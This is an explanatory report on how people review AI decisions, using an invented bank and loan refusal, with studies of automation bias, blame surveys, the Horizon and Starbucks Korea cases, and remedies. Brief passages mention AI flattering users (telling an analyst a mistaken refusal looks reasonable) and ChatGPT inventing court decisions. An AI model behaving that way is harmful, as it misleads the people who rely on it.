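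Reviewers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative than their ratings of how confident they were. People who caught one defect and missed another tended to say they had checked more thoroughly on the one they caught. They also spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect, compared with 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. A manager judging the quality of a review would learn more by asking what the analyst checked than by asking how sure she is.

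Seeing the agent fail made people more careful, but apparently not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects right after a task in which the checks had exposed an error, but only 1 of 11 if they had completed one faultless task in between. These numbers are small, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty.

In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. They caught more of the errors where the AI had wrongly reported something (51 per cent) than where it had missed something (40 per cent), which fits the idea that omissions are harder to notice.

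| Experiment | What people checked | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mishra and colleagues | Advice on used-car prices | 39% | 28% |
| Beck and colleagues | Emissions figures | 31% to 82%, by type of error | Roughly a third (estimate) |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | Computer code | 39% | – |
| *EduPanel* | Assessments of teaching videos | 44% | 10% |

In all four experiments, at least a quarter of the outputs were wrong, a higher error rate than a bank would accept from a lending model. People are better at catching errors when errors are common, so bank reviewers may catch a smaller share of them than these participants did. They probably also reject fewer correct outputs, because they have less reason to expect a mistake.

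### When review adds more errors than it removes

A simple formula shows why the system's own error rate matters so much. Suppose that the AI is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and that reviewers fix a share *d* of its errors and spoil a share *f* of its correct outputs. The error rate after review is then

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first part is the errors that reviewers miss, and the second is the errors they introduce. The table applies the formula to 10,000 files, assuming reviewers fix 50% of errors (*d*) and spoil 1% of correct outputs (*f*). These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any bank.

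| | AI wrong in 5% of files | AI wrong in 1% of files |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors that reviewers fix | 250 | 50 |
| Correct decisions that reviewers spoil | 95 | 99 |
| Errors after review | 345 (3.45%) | 149 (1.49%) |

Review removes almost a third of the weaker model's errors. But when the same reviewers check the better model's decisions just as carefully, they increase the number of errors by about half, because there are fewer errors to fix and slightly more correct decisions that they can wrongly change.

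Review lowers the error rate only if reviewers correct more errors than they introduce, which happens when *e* is greater than *f* / (*d* + *f*). This threshold is about 2 per cent for these reviewers, but for the people who judged car prices, the AI would have had to be wrong more than about 42 per cent of the time before their changes helped. If a vendor supplied a better model and a bank kept the same review process, the AI's error rate could fall below the bank's threshold without the bank noticing, and review would then add more errors than it removed.

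The example assumes that reviewers behave the same way with both models, but they probably would not. If the better model made them less suspicious, they might fix only a quarter of its errors but spoil just one correct output in 500. Review would then lower the error rate from 1 per cent to about 0.95 per cent, and the bank would be paying people to read 10,000 files to remove a net five or so errors.

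As models improve, the errors that remain may also be harder to catch. Models will probably stop confusing digits before they stop misapplying complicated rules, and Beck's participants caught far fewer of the misapplied rules. If so, *d* would fall even if reviewers stayed equally alert.

Whether review is worthwhile also depends on how long it takes. In an example from *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a full check of a financial draft takes 27 minutes and a missed error takes up ten hours. Checking every draft is then worthwhile only if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts contain an error (27 minutes divided by 600). An AI reviewer given the job caught 32 per cent of the errors when it could look up one line of the accounts, 48 per cent with three lines and all of them with nine. A person's results would not be exactly the same, but a quick look by a person is no substitute for a full check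 either.

A bank with a good model may still have reason to keep its reviewers, because the relevant error rate is the one among the files they review. A traffic-light system sends analysts the amber files, where the model is presumably wrong more often than it is overall. If it were wrong in 20 per cent of them, the reviewers in the example would cut that to 10.8 per cent.

### Bankers' worries about inattentive reviewers

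Bankers as well as regulators have begun to doubt how attentive reviewers are. In *Another potential AI problem*, Crosman (2026) reported in June that bank leaders were starting to worry about "automation complacency", in which bored employees overlook the mistakes of a model that is usually right.

In April, Wolters Kluwer's *AI Risk and Governance Index* (2026) asked 230 US banking professionals which human factor most threatened their efforts to use AI safely. Thirty-four per cent chose automation bias, 27 per cent badly aligned incentives, 21 per cent a lack of skills and 17 per cent staff's use of unapproved AI tools. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products to banks, and respondents could choose only from these four answers. The survey shows how they rank the risks, but not how often reviewers miss AI errors. The index also points out that a bank that rewards staff for speed and volume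 teaches them to accept what the AI produces.

Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in anti-money-laundering work depends less on getting information faster than on recognising when not to trust a machine's output. Campbell (2026), in *Beware the AI sycophant and 'cognitive surrender'*, reports that AI programs can reinforce people's bad decisions. For example, an analyst who asks a chatbot whether her refusal looks reasonable may be told that it does even if it is a mistake.

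Employees seem more confident in their own checks. In an April survey of 2,078 US workers by the research platform Founder Reports, which the Miami Herald published, 77 per cent said that they reviewed colleagues' AI-assisted work more carefully than work done entirely by people. They may well do so, but they could still miss errors, just as the programmers missed defects despite their confidence.

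### What an average error rate leaves out

An error rate counts every mistake equally, even though a wrongly refused mortgage can lose a family its home and a slightly low credit limit may do little harm. In the example with the better model, reviewers fixed 50 errors and introduced 99. If the 50 included most of the serious errors and the 99 were mainly unnecessary requests for another payslip, customers would be better off even though the error rate had risen. It is uncertain whether reviewers catch the most serious errors, because these experiments did not weight mistakes by harm.

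The experiments also removed much of what a human reviewer can offer. Participants who judged car prices saw the same kinds of information as the AI and could not inspect the car or call the seller. A bank analyst can call the applicant's employer, or may know that a local factory has just reopened. Some reviewers do seem to outperform an algorithm's recommendations. *Man and machine* mentions research in which a subset of judges did, although people in laboratory experiments generally did not. A bank would have to find out which of its analysts also outperform its algorithm.

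Appeals are another reason to keep human reviewers. Customers who contest a refusal are more likely than other refused customers to have been refused wrongly, so a reviewer who reads their files will find more errors per hour than one who reads files at random. Customers who appeal also bring new evidence, which makes the errors easier to see.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that people who review only a system's overall performance can oversee far more decisions but learn late about harm to individuals. At the bank, one customer's complaint revealed in four months that the model misread parental benefit, an error the monthly totals might not have revealed for years.

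## Where do formal responsibility and employees' beliefs part?

When an AI system causes an error at work, the law usually holds the firm responsible. But many people who use these systems think an individual should answer for the error, and managers are often unsure who should. Employees who expect to be blamed may be right even if they misread the rules, because an employer can discipline someone whom no regulator would pursue. In the worst documented case, the Post Office Horizon scandal, people went to prison over accounting figures they could not check.

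### What leaders, professionals and workers say

Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, surveyed leaders and their staff for its *2026 AI Adoption Report* (2026), which it published in October with the market research firm GBK Collective. The survey covered 1,416 people at large US companies, according to the press release, Business Wire's *Strong ROI for AI Nearly 3X More Common When Companies Measure Growth* (2026).

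Survey respondents were split over whom to blame. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that managers find it unclear who should answer for failures as companies give AI systems more autonomy. At the invented bank, the analyst's manager would probably be the first to decide whether the wrong refusal was an honest mistake. If he has no settled view, his decision might depend on how angry the customer is.

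Leaders and staff also disagree about AI training, which 78 per cent of leaders but only 56 per cent of entry- and mid-level employees believe is adequate. These figures don't measure blame, but the gap could easily lead to a dispute about it. A leader who thinks the analyst knew how the model worked will probably put her mistake down to carelessness, while the analyst may think the bank never taught her what she needed to know.

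The survey's "leaders" range from managers to chief executives, so these figures don't separate the analyst's manager from the board. Grouping them together can hide large differences. For example, 48 per cent of vice-presidents and above said they worried that AI was eroding their own skills or thinking, as did 46 per cent of entry- and mid-level staff, but only 32 per cent of managers and directors did.

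Two-thirds of these companies use AI agents to complete tasks or run workflows, but only 17 per cent let agents act autonomously. In most of the others, a person is presumably still involved before the agent's work takes effect, and that person is easy to blame if something goes wrong.

Professionals most often hold the user responsible for an AI-assisted error. In a 2026 Thomson Reuters survey, 47 per cent of respondents put the final responsibility on the individual professional, according to *What a coffee tumbler tells us about responsibility in the AI era* (Engelland, 2026). Thomson Reuters sells AI tools to lawyers and accountants, so it has some interest in the idea that users are responsible for mistakes.

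Tilo (2026) reports in *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* that workers in another survey blamed leaders and safety teams, not employees, when AI-written safety documents that nobody had reviewed led to an injury.

Surveys of businesses and senior staff mostly find disagreement about who is responsible for AI. *ABBYY Study Finds Healthcare Leaders Can’t Agree Who Is Responsible* (Pennic, 2026) reports that healthcare leaders were divided over accountability and that only 23 per cent completely trusted AI's accuracy. *UK businesses are more excited about AI than ever before* (Moore, 2026) reports that IBM found a similar split among UK businesses. ABBYY and IBM both sell AI products, and businesses that are unsure who is responsible have good reason to buy help. The studies covered in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026) differed on who was to blame, with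 answers including the chief technology officer, the vendor and the board.

### Why the surveys disagree

The questions in the two surveys concerned different mistakes, so the results don't show that professionals blame themselves while workers blame their bosses. Nobody had reviewed the safety documents, so the obvious failure was management's, for letting them go out unchecked. The Thomson Reuters question was about professionals who had used AI in their own work. Respondents in both surveys may have blamed whoever let the AI's output through, which at the invented bank would be the analyst.

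The professionals may also have described their own position correctly. Lawyers, unlike bank analysts, owe personal duties to the court. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, two lawyers filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and in 2023 the judge ordered them and their firm to pay a $5,000 penalty. A lawyer who expects to answer personally for an AI system's mistake is therefore broadly right about the rules. A loan analyst with the same belief would be mostly wrong about the law, though a compliance analyst who ignored a suspicious payment could be held personally responsible.

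The question "who is responsible?" can also mean at least three things: who ought to answer for the mistake, whom the rules make answerable, or whom the employer will punish. The loan analyst might say that the bank ought to answer for the error, that the rules make it answerable, and that she will be punished anyway. These beliefs are consistent, but a survey with one question would record only one of them. To measure the mismatch properly, researchers would have to ask all three questions about the same error, then compare the second answer with the actual rules and the third with what employers do.

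Experts are not much clearer about how to assign responsibility. In September 2026, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and the consulting firm BCG asked a panel of AI experts whether governance that treats AI agents as autonomous decision makers will fail. Of the 29 who responded, 72 per cent agreed that it will, according to SmarterArticles' *The Moral Crumple Zone* (2026). The resulting article advised firms to name an accountable person for every decision, and also to govern the whole system so that developers and the firm share responsibility. SmarterArticles points out that naming a person is much easier than arranging shared responsibility. A firm that only names a person could leave the analyst accountable for a model she did not choose.

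### Elish and the stuck valve

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described that danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a person absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisations behind it.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, a relief valve in the reactor's cooling system stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators thought the valve had closed because a light on the control panel had gone out, but the light showed only whether the valve was receiving the electrical signal to open. Misleading readings from other instruments also made them think the reactor had too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted.

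A presidential commission concluded that the operators' actions were the main reason a minor incident became a serious accident. But it attributed those actions to poor training, unclear procedures and a badly designed control room. Operators at an Ohio plant had made a similar mistake with a similar valve 18 months earlier, and nobody had passed the lesson on. Even so, "operator error" was the simplest way to explain the accident.

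The loan analyst's screen, like the signal light, showed accurate information but left out what the person relying on it needed to know. The model's listed reasons correctly showed that it had marked the customer down for low income, but not that the income was only temporarily low. Similarly, the light did not show the position of the valve.

Elish objects to inquiries that stop at the nearest person because they leave out people who had more control over the conditions. Operators can still be at fault on this view. Those at Three Mile Island did make the accident worse, and the analyst could have read page nine. The idea is difficult to apply because there is no agreed amount of control below which blame becomes unfair. If the analyst had refused the loan without opening the file, calling her a moral crumple zone would be a poor excuse.

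### Five burdens on people who test AI tools

In a 2026 article, Choroszewicz draws on two and a half years of fieldwork in two Finnish public-sector organisations that were trying out three generative AI tools for administrative and front-line work. Such tools include assistants like Microsoft 365 Copilot. Choroszewicz identifies five mechanisms that turned the tools' users into moral crumple zones. The table gives invented examples of how each could arise if the bank gave its analysts an AI assistant to summarise files.

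| Mechanism | How it could arise at the bank |
|---|---|
| Everyone assumes that a human oversees the tool and is liable for its output | The guidance for staff ends with "always check the summary", so any mistake in one counts as a failure to check |
| Suppliers market immature tools as "sparring buddies" | Analysts expect a capable partner and get an unfinished product |
| Users have to learn by trial and error | An analyst discovers that the tool skips attachments only after it has skipped one that mattered |
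| Users can see little of how the tool was developed | Nobody can tell her which kinds of document the vendor tested |
| The tool is persuasive but fallible, so users must stay vigilant | A wrong summary reads as well as a right one, and she has to suspect all of them |

All of these mechanisms can arise without an employer wanting a scapegoat. An instruction to check the output looks like sensible advice, and a trial is supposed to reveal a tool's faults. Together they cause trouble because users are told to catch errors without the information that would help them do so.

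Choroszewicz also argues that putting users in this position tends to shield the tools from wider scrutiny. If the bank records each bad summary as an analyst's oversight, the analysts will look careless and the tool reliable. The bank would then have no evidence that anyone else was at fault, and the model team would have no reason to complain to the vendor.

Fieldwork of this length can show how such a situation develops, which a single questionnaire could not. This fieldwork covers only two organisations in one country, however, and people testing a new tool may face more faults and uncertainty than people using an established one. The five mechanisms also describe how users came to carry responsibility, but an employee can carry it for years without anyone punishing her, as long as nothing serious goes wrong.

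### When AI incidents become public

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, a public collection based mainly on news reports. They found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to accountability. Whether anyone responded to an incident, and how, depended heavily on who had built the system, who had been harmed and how badly.

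This complicates Elish's account, in which somebody always takes the blame, because in many public incidents nobody seems to. But the database is a poor source on blamed employees, since journalists report a crash or a biased hiring tool but seldom hear that a bank put a note on an analyst's file. Blame may fall very differently inside firms than among the developers and companies in the news.

De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) used the same database to study causes in *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*. They collected 1,256 incidents up to November 2025 and used a language model to identify the 286 that happened at work. On a test set of 100 incidents, the model's choices matched the researchers' slightly better than the two researchers' choices matched each other.

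The researchers then compared the AI systems in the incidents with what workers wanted for the same tasks. They asked 202 workers to rate, for instance, whether a system that drafts a legal case should be imaginative or practical. If workers wanted a practical system, the researchers used the language model to assess from news reports whether the actual system had been too imaginative and whether a practical one would have avoided the harm. If both were true, they counted the incident as a misalignment. By this test, misalignment contributed to 83 per cent of the incidents for which they had matching tasks.

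Finally, the researchers asked 197 developers what they would have preferred. The researchers attributed a task's misalignment to developers if the developers also wanted the trait that had caused it. This was the case for 74 per cent of misaligned tasks, although the paper's outline of the method gives 293 of 378, or about 78 per cent. Developers valued speed and efficiency more than workers did.

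These figures suggest that many workplace incidents begin with design choices that the user did not make, but they are weaker evidence than they appear. The developers in the survey had not built the systems in the incidents, so their preferences show only what developers generally want. The figures also rely on a language model's assessments, based on news reports, of what would have happened with a different system, which even an investigator with full access might find hard to determine. And a design choice can contribute to an error that the user should still have caught. At the invented bank, the wrong refusal depended on both the model's treatment of parental benefit and the unread letter.

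### The Post Office and its branch operators

The Horizon scandal shows how far an organisation can go in blaming the people nearest to a faulty system. Horizon was ordinary accounting software, not AI. Fujitsu supplied it to the Post Office, a state-owned company, which began installing it in branches across the UK in 1999. The self-employed sub-postmasters who ran most branches started to see shortfalls in their accounts that they could not explain.

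The Post Office told operators they had to repay the money. It also prosecuted hundreds of operators and their staff itself, for theft, fraud or false accounting. Courts convicted more than 900 people in cases that relied on Horizon, including some brought by other authorities. Some went to prison, and many others lost their businesses or homes. The public inquiry, chaired by Sir Wyn Williams, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

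The operators had very little control. They could not see the underlying data that might have revealed a fault, and Horizon had no function for disputing a shortfall. To keep trading at the end of an accounting period, they had to pay the missing sum or agree to settle it later. Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely, but the Post Office denied this for years.

In 2019 Mr Justice Fraser held in the High Court that the main contract made operators responsible for losses from their own negligence, carelessness or error, and for losses their assistants caused, but not for every shortfall that Horizon displayed. In a second judgment that year, he found that bugs could produce false shortfalls and that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust". The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament quashed hundreds more by statute in 2024.

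The first ruling matters more for employees' beliefs. Operators who thought they would have to pay for any shortfall were wrong about their contract, but the Post Office enforced that rule in practice for nearly twenty years. An operator whose lawyer had told her she was not liable for a software fault might still have lost her savings.

### The Starbucks Korea slogan

In a quite different case in May 2026, Starbucks Korea promoted a coffee tumbler called the Tank and named 18 May "Tank Day". On that date in 1980, South Korean soldiers with tanks had put down a pro-democracy uprising in Gwangju, killing hundreds of civilians. The slogan, about slapping the tumbler on a desk, also recalled a notorious lie from 1987, when police officers who had tortured a student to death claimed that he died after somebody slapped a desk.

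Engelland recounts the company's explanation. A team in a hurry had asked an AI system for slogans and used one, and nobody had thought about the date. The campaign went through a four-stage process with seven sign-offs. Several people approved it without opening the attached file, and the company skipped the legal review to save time.

The company removed five marketers, and its chief executive was gone within a week. The article is inconsistent about whether a division head was also removed or was still awaiting the rest of the inquiry. The company also closed its shops early and trained about 24,000 employees in history and cultural sensitivity, although its baristas had nothing to do with the campaign.

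The affair is only partly about AI. An AI system suggested the slogan, but nothing in the article indicates that it chose the tumbler's name or the date, and "Tank Day" on 18 May would have caused outrage with any slogan. The simpler remedy was for the people who approved the campaign to open the file. Engelland argues that the same model would also have spotted the problem immediately if asked to read the finished campaign, which is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it.

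| | Post Office Horizon | Starbucks Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Accounting software, not AI | An AI system that suggested a slogan |
| Who suffered for the error first | Branch operators and their staff | Marketers and the chief executive |
| Could they have found the error? | Hardly, without access to the data | Yes, by reading the campaign with the date in mind |
| How long the employer took to act against senior people | Many years | Less than a week |

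The marketers therefore fit Elish's idea less well than the branch operators do. They had real control over the campaign, and they and their chief executive all lost their jobs. Engelland still makes a fair criticism, drawing on the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who distinguishes two ways to approach any failure. One is to identify the people closest to the mistake and punish them. The other is to assume that they acted sensibly from their own point of view and ask why the mistake had seemed reasonable. Dismissing five marketers does not show why people approved a file they had not opened, or whether they would do it again.

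Both cases are famous because they were extreme, so they can't show how often employers blame the wrong person. A bank that quietly corrects a wrong refusal and forgives its analyst is unlikely to make the news. To estimate a rate, researchers would need a list of all the AI errors at a sample of firms, including harmless ones, with a record of what each person had controlled and what happened to them, but no such list appears to exist.

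### Passing decisions on

Employees who expect more blame than they would face under the rules may protect themselves at the customer's expense, while those who expect less may stop checking the AI's output. The evidence for these effects is uneven.

It is fairly well documented that some employees pass on more AI-assisted work for further review. In the ALEX-3 experiment, managers passed on more documents when they thought an "AI employee" had written them, but only in firms that listed AI agents on their organisation charts. Korn Ferry's *The New Excuse* puts the increase at 44 per cent, without limiting it to those firms.

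Fear of blame is a less certain explanation, because those managers also took less accountability for the documents, and people who feel less accountable should have less to fear. Fear is a more convincing motive for money-laundering analysts, since wrongly closing an alert could have far worse consequences for them than wrongly escalating it, but this is an inference from their incentives. Researchers could test it by telling some analysts that the bank will not discipline honest mistakes, then comparing how many alerts they and the other analysts escalate.

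Employees can also protect themselves by agreeing with the AI system, and a multi-year field study by Mayer and colleagues provides some direct evidence of this. According to SmarterArticles' summary, where employees could not keep learning from the people to whom they explained decisions, the duty to explain tended to become pressure to accept the AI's answer. The study followed only a few organisations, and it is hard to tell whether employees wanted to avoid blame or simply lacked better information. Either way, the customer meets an employee who does not want to question the refusal.

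### Keeping quiet about errors

This effect was especially damaging in the Horizon case. Some branch operators covered the shortfalls with their own money and told nobody. Others signed accounts they knew were wrong so that they could open the next day, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting. Their fear of blame helped create the evidence against them. Many also recalled the helpline telling them that nobody else had such problems. As long as each operator believed this and stayed silent, few could see that the shortfalls had a common cause.

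Researchers have documented employees hiding AI's role in their work, but not how this affects error reports. The German loan officers hid the system's part in their refusals, mainly to protect their standing as experts, and many employees in the Melbourne survey hid their own use of AI. Neither finding shows that people hide mistakes because they expect to be blamed for the AI's failings.

Research on hospitals makes this plausible. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), the organisational researcher Amy Edmondson compared how often nursing teams recorded medication errors and found that well-led teams tended to record more. She attributed this to staff in those teams being less afraid to report mistakes, so the difference lay at least partly in the reporting. Similarly, if a bank's analysts report almost no AI errors, the model may be good or the analysts may be afraid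 to report its mistakes.

Suppose the analyst discovers the letter on page nine a week after the refusal. Let *R* be the penalty for reporting her mistake, *q* the probability that somebody else will find it if she stays silent, and *B* the penalty if they do. If she thinks only of herself, she stays silent whenever *qB* is less than *R*. If one wrongly refused customer in twenty complains successfully, the bank would have to punish a concealed mistake more than twenty times as harshly as a reported one to give her a selfish reason to report it. These numbers are invented, and most people have other reasons to be honest. But the example suggests that a moderate penalty for reporting mistakes could be enough to keep the model team from learning about the problem.

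### Signing without reading

In the Starbucks Korea affair, the company admitted that people had approved AI-assisted work without reading it. Their reasons can only be guessed at. They were in a hurry, but each may also have believed that with seven names on the approval, any blame would fall on somebody else. If so, several of them probably underestimated their own risk of being held responsible.

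A long list of signatures can add little protection if the signers rely on one another. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that anyone who reads the file has a 50 per cent chance of noticing the problem. If all seven people read it independently, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5⁷, or less than 1 per cent. But if each relies on the others and opens the file only one time in five, each has a 10 per cent chance of noticing the problem, and the chance that all seven miss it is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent. One person who always reads the file and signs alone has a 50 per cent chance of missing it.

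Expecting too much blame might have the same effect as expecting too little. Fear of blame gives the analyst a reason to read a file only if she expects reading it to reduce the blame. If she believes the bank will blame her equally for any wrong refusal with her name on it, whether she read every page or none, then turning to page nine won't protect her from blame, and she still has thirty-nine other files to finish that day. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewers reason like this. They would have some grounds to, since participants in the triage experiment blamed the nurse just as much when the system had been badly designed.

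## Which measures make responsibility clearer and fairer?

Telling reviewers they are responsible does little on its own. They seem to check better when they feel accountable for accuracy, know how the system goes wrong and have enough time, although most of the evidence comes from students and online participants. There are good arguments for naming an owner for each system, giving staff explanations to pass on and protecting people who report errors, but hardly anyone has tested these measures in a bank.

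### Making reviewers answer for accuracy

The oldest experiments used simulated flights. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes one in which 80 students had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering a red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and recommended actions. The aid failed to announce six events, and students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. It also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them, although they knew that the gauges were always right and the aid was not. Students with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall than those without it.

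In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some students that they would have to justify their performance in a similar simulation. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Holding students accountable for other things, such as how quickly they responded, did not help. Judging a bank's analysts mainly on how many files they close is much like holding the students accountable for speed.

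Professionals were harder to influence. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation Bias* that holding professional pilots accountable for their work in a flight simulator made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did do better, but this may be because careful pilots are more inclined to feel that way. A later experiment with 52 students, reported in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, was more encouraging. Students made more mistakes when an aid for identifying combat targets was right 60 per cent of the time instead of 80, but this difference disappeared among those whom the researchers held accountable.

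The most relevant recent test is *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026), which reports six experiments on customer service and marketing tasks with 1,370 participants, including 160 retail workers. In one experiment, participants checked four AI-written social media posts for a clothes shop. Two of the posts contradicted the shop's instructions, for example by claiming that it was open all day and night. Some participants read that they had to verify everything and justify their decisions to a manager, while others read that a basic check was enough.

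Participants who felt less accountable reported more complacency, and more complacent participants were more likely to accept the wrong posts. However, Le and Kunz's analysis appears to be based on how accountable participants felt rather than which instructions they had read. If so, it has the same weakness as the finding about pilots. The instructions raised participants' sense of accountability only from 5.63 to 6.07 on a seven-point scale.

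Telling reviewers what the system gets wrong may be more useful than reminding them of their responsibility. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI dashboard. Participants who had read about possible system errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, but those who had read about their own responsibility did not. People who checked more tended to choose better-suited applicants. A warning that the model misreads parental benefit would probably help the loan analyst more than a reminder that her name is on the form.

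### Judging how people decided

An employer can hold someone accountable for the result of a decision or for how they reached it. Suppose one analyst reads a whole file and approves a loan, but the customer unexpectedly loses his job and defaults. Another analyst skims a file and approves a loan that the customer repays. A bank that looks only at results will punish the first analyst, who was more careful.

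Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed experiments on how accountability affects judgement and concluded that people tend to judge better when they expect to answer for how they decided than when they expect to answer only for the result. People who expect to be judged on their process have a reason to consider evidence on both sides, since they may have to explain why they ignored some of it. Those who expect to be judged on the outcome, which depends partly on luck, are more inclined to defend a decision that is going badly.

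But judging the process can also become a ritual in which people spend their effort looking rigorous, as Tetlock and Mellers (2011) warn in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter about intelligence analysts. A loan analyst whose bank checks whether she opened every page could click through them all without reading any. People game outcome targets too. Managers at the food company Heinz, whose bonuses depended on rising profits, changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company.

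The benefits of judging the process may also depend on the task. In three studies reported in *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011), process accountability improved judgement when people could weigh each clue separately, but not when the meaning of one clue depended on another. The clues in money-laundering alerts often depend on each other. For example, a large cash deposit means something different if the customer has just sold a boat.

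Le and Kunz found some evidence in favour of judging outcomes rather than procedure. In their experiment on a warranty claim, participants who expected the company to judge whether they had followed procedure were more inclined to rely on a wrong AI-written letter the more complacent they were. Among those who expected it to judge the result, complacency made no significant difference. But for participants with average complacency, the type of accountability did not significantly change this inclination, so the experiment does not clearly favour either type.

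Judging people on both process and results therefore seems best. Tetlock and Mellers give the example of finance firms that reward traders for profits but can dismiss them for taking more risk than the rules allow, even if the risk pays off. A bank could judge individual analysts mainly on how they handled a sample of files, and use results across thousands of files to judge the model, the workload and the procedure. Bad luck affects those combined results much less than it affects one analyst's worst case.

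### One owner for each system

When several departments share a system, each can assume that another is watching it. Naming one owner gives staff someone to report faults to and the bank someone to question if nothing is done. An experiment by Le and Kunz slightly supports making individuals clearly responsible. Complacent participants were less willing to check an AI-made clinic schedule if they worked as part of a team, but not if they worked alone. However, the team participants also read that errors could disrupt everyone's work, so teamwork was not the only difference.

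*Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?* (2026), an article on the human resources site People Managing People, argues that naming a responsible person achieves little by itself. Many organisations have put an executive in charge of "AI governance" on paper. But if a manager gives an AI agent a goal and lets it choose the method, nobody may have set a standard that the executive could defend.

Whether naming an owner clarifies responsibility or only selects who will be blamed depends on what the owner can change. At the invented bank, an owner who could suspend the scoring model, pay for tests on unusual incomes and hire more analysts would have a good deal of control over wrongful refusals. A project manager named as owner who could do none of this would be in a moral crumple zone. Before anyone accepts the post, the bank should write down the owner's powers and budget, and what happens if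 senior management refuses a request for more.

The owner also needs a record of what the system was supposed to do. *Accountable AI Delegation in Banking* (Kurz, Alidemi and Schmidt, 2026) describes a doubtful payment for which the bank can choose a check that is faster for the customer or a slower one that takes staff less effort. If the system chooses the slower check, the bank may have told it to save staff effort, or somebody may have garbled an instruction to put the customer first. A record of the payment's amount, time and result would be the same in both cases, so an investigator needs the instruction that the bank authorised and any approved changes to it.

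Reversing the instruction changed how the system handled 96 of 576 constructed situations. The system always followed the instruction it received, so it would have passed a test of whether it obeyed orders. An inquiry that lacked the original instruction could easily blame the employee who approved the result.

### Proof that a reviewer can say no

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) says effective oversight requires the power to change what happens and access to the relevant information. Overseers also need enough self-control and suitable intentions. A bored analyst who wants to go home may lack both, even with full authority.

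Reviewers also need enough time to act. Kurz and colleagues offer a simple test for payments that a person monitors. The times needed to detect a problem, notify someone, assess it and stop the payment must add up to no more than the time before the bank commits to paying. Suppose the bank commits to a payment after 60 minutes. If detection takes 1 minute, the alert waits 45 minutes in a queue, the analyst needs 12 minutes to assess it and stopping the payment takes 5, the total is 63 minutes. The analyst would be three minutes too late, even though she has a stop button and the authority to use it.

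Heavy workloads may matter most when the work is complicated. In Le and Kunz's experiment on refund requests, the link between feeling unaccountable and being complacent was strongest when participants had both a complicated procedure and several urgent tasks. A bank might therefore get much of the benefit for less money by lowering the daily target only for difficult files.

To show that its reviewers have real power, an employer would need more than a policy that permits overrides. These records would help.

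| What the bank claims | What it should record | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers have enough time | How long each file stayed open, and how long the file was | Forty-page files take no longer than four-page ones |
| They have the right information | Which documents and known faults the screen showed them | Only the model team knows about the faults |
| They can override the system | Overrides attempted, completed and later reversed | Disagreeing needs a supervisor's approval, but agreeing does not |
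| Overriding does not harm them | Appraisals and bonuses, compared for equally accurate staff | People who override more get worse appraisals |
| Somebody is always available | Staff cover, and the time from alert to payment | Payments leave before anyone reads the alert |

Such records can also mislead, because a file may stay open while the analyst is away from the desk. Staff may resent close monitoring too, as call-centre workers do. The bank could limit these problems by using the figures to judge the team's workload and checking an individual's record only after a specific complaint.

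Reviewers can also keep the authority to overrule an AI system but become less able to notice its errors. Tech Policy Press' *AI efficiency can undermine accountability even with humans in the loop* describes research that linked systems giving direct answers to growing reliance on them. When such a system later gave wrong guidance, people were worse at noticing even obvious errors. A bank should therefore test its reviewers again after some months of use, not just after their training.

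### Explanations that staff can pass on

Front-desk staff need explanations that make sense to a customer. Lee and colleagues recommend "relay-capable" explanations, which include the reasons for a decision and what would change it. In a design exercise, the finance workers they interviewed created explanations for customers rather than for themselves.

In the refused-loan case, the adviser could have told the customer: "We treated your parental benefit as your permanent income. If you can show when you are going back to work, an analyst will look at your application again." That explanation would have drawn attention to the letter on page nine within days instead of after four months, and spared the adviser from inventing a reason, as loan officers did at the German bank.

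But the explanation has to be true. If a model uses hundreds of factors, a short reason may be easy to understand but have little to do with the decision. Advice about what to change can also sound like a promise. A customer who pays off a credit card as suggested and is refused again will probably blame the adviser. The wording should make clear whether the change would secure the loan or only another review. No published experiment seems to have tested whether such explanations stop staff from hiding the system's role, and the recommendation rests on interviews with five finance workers.

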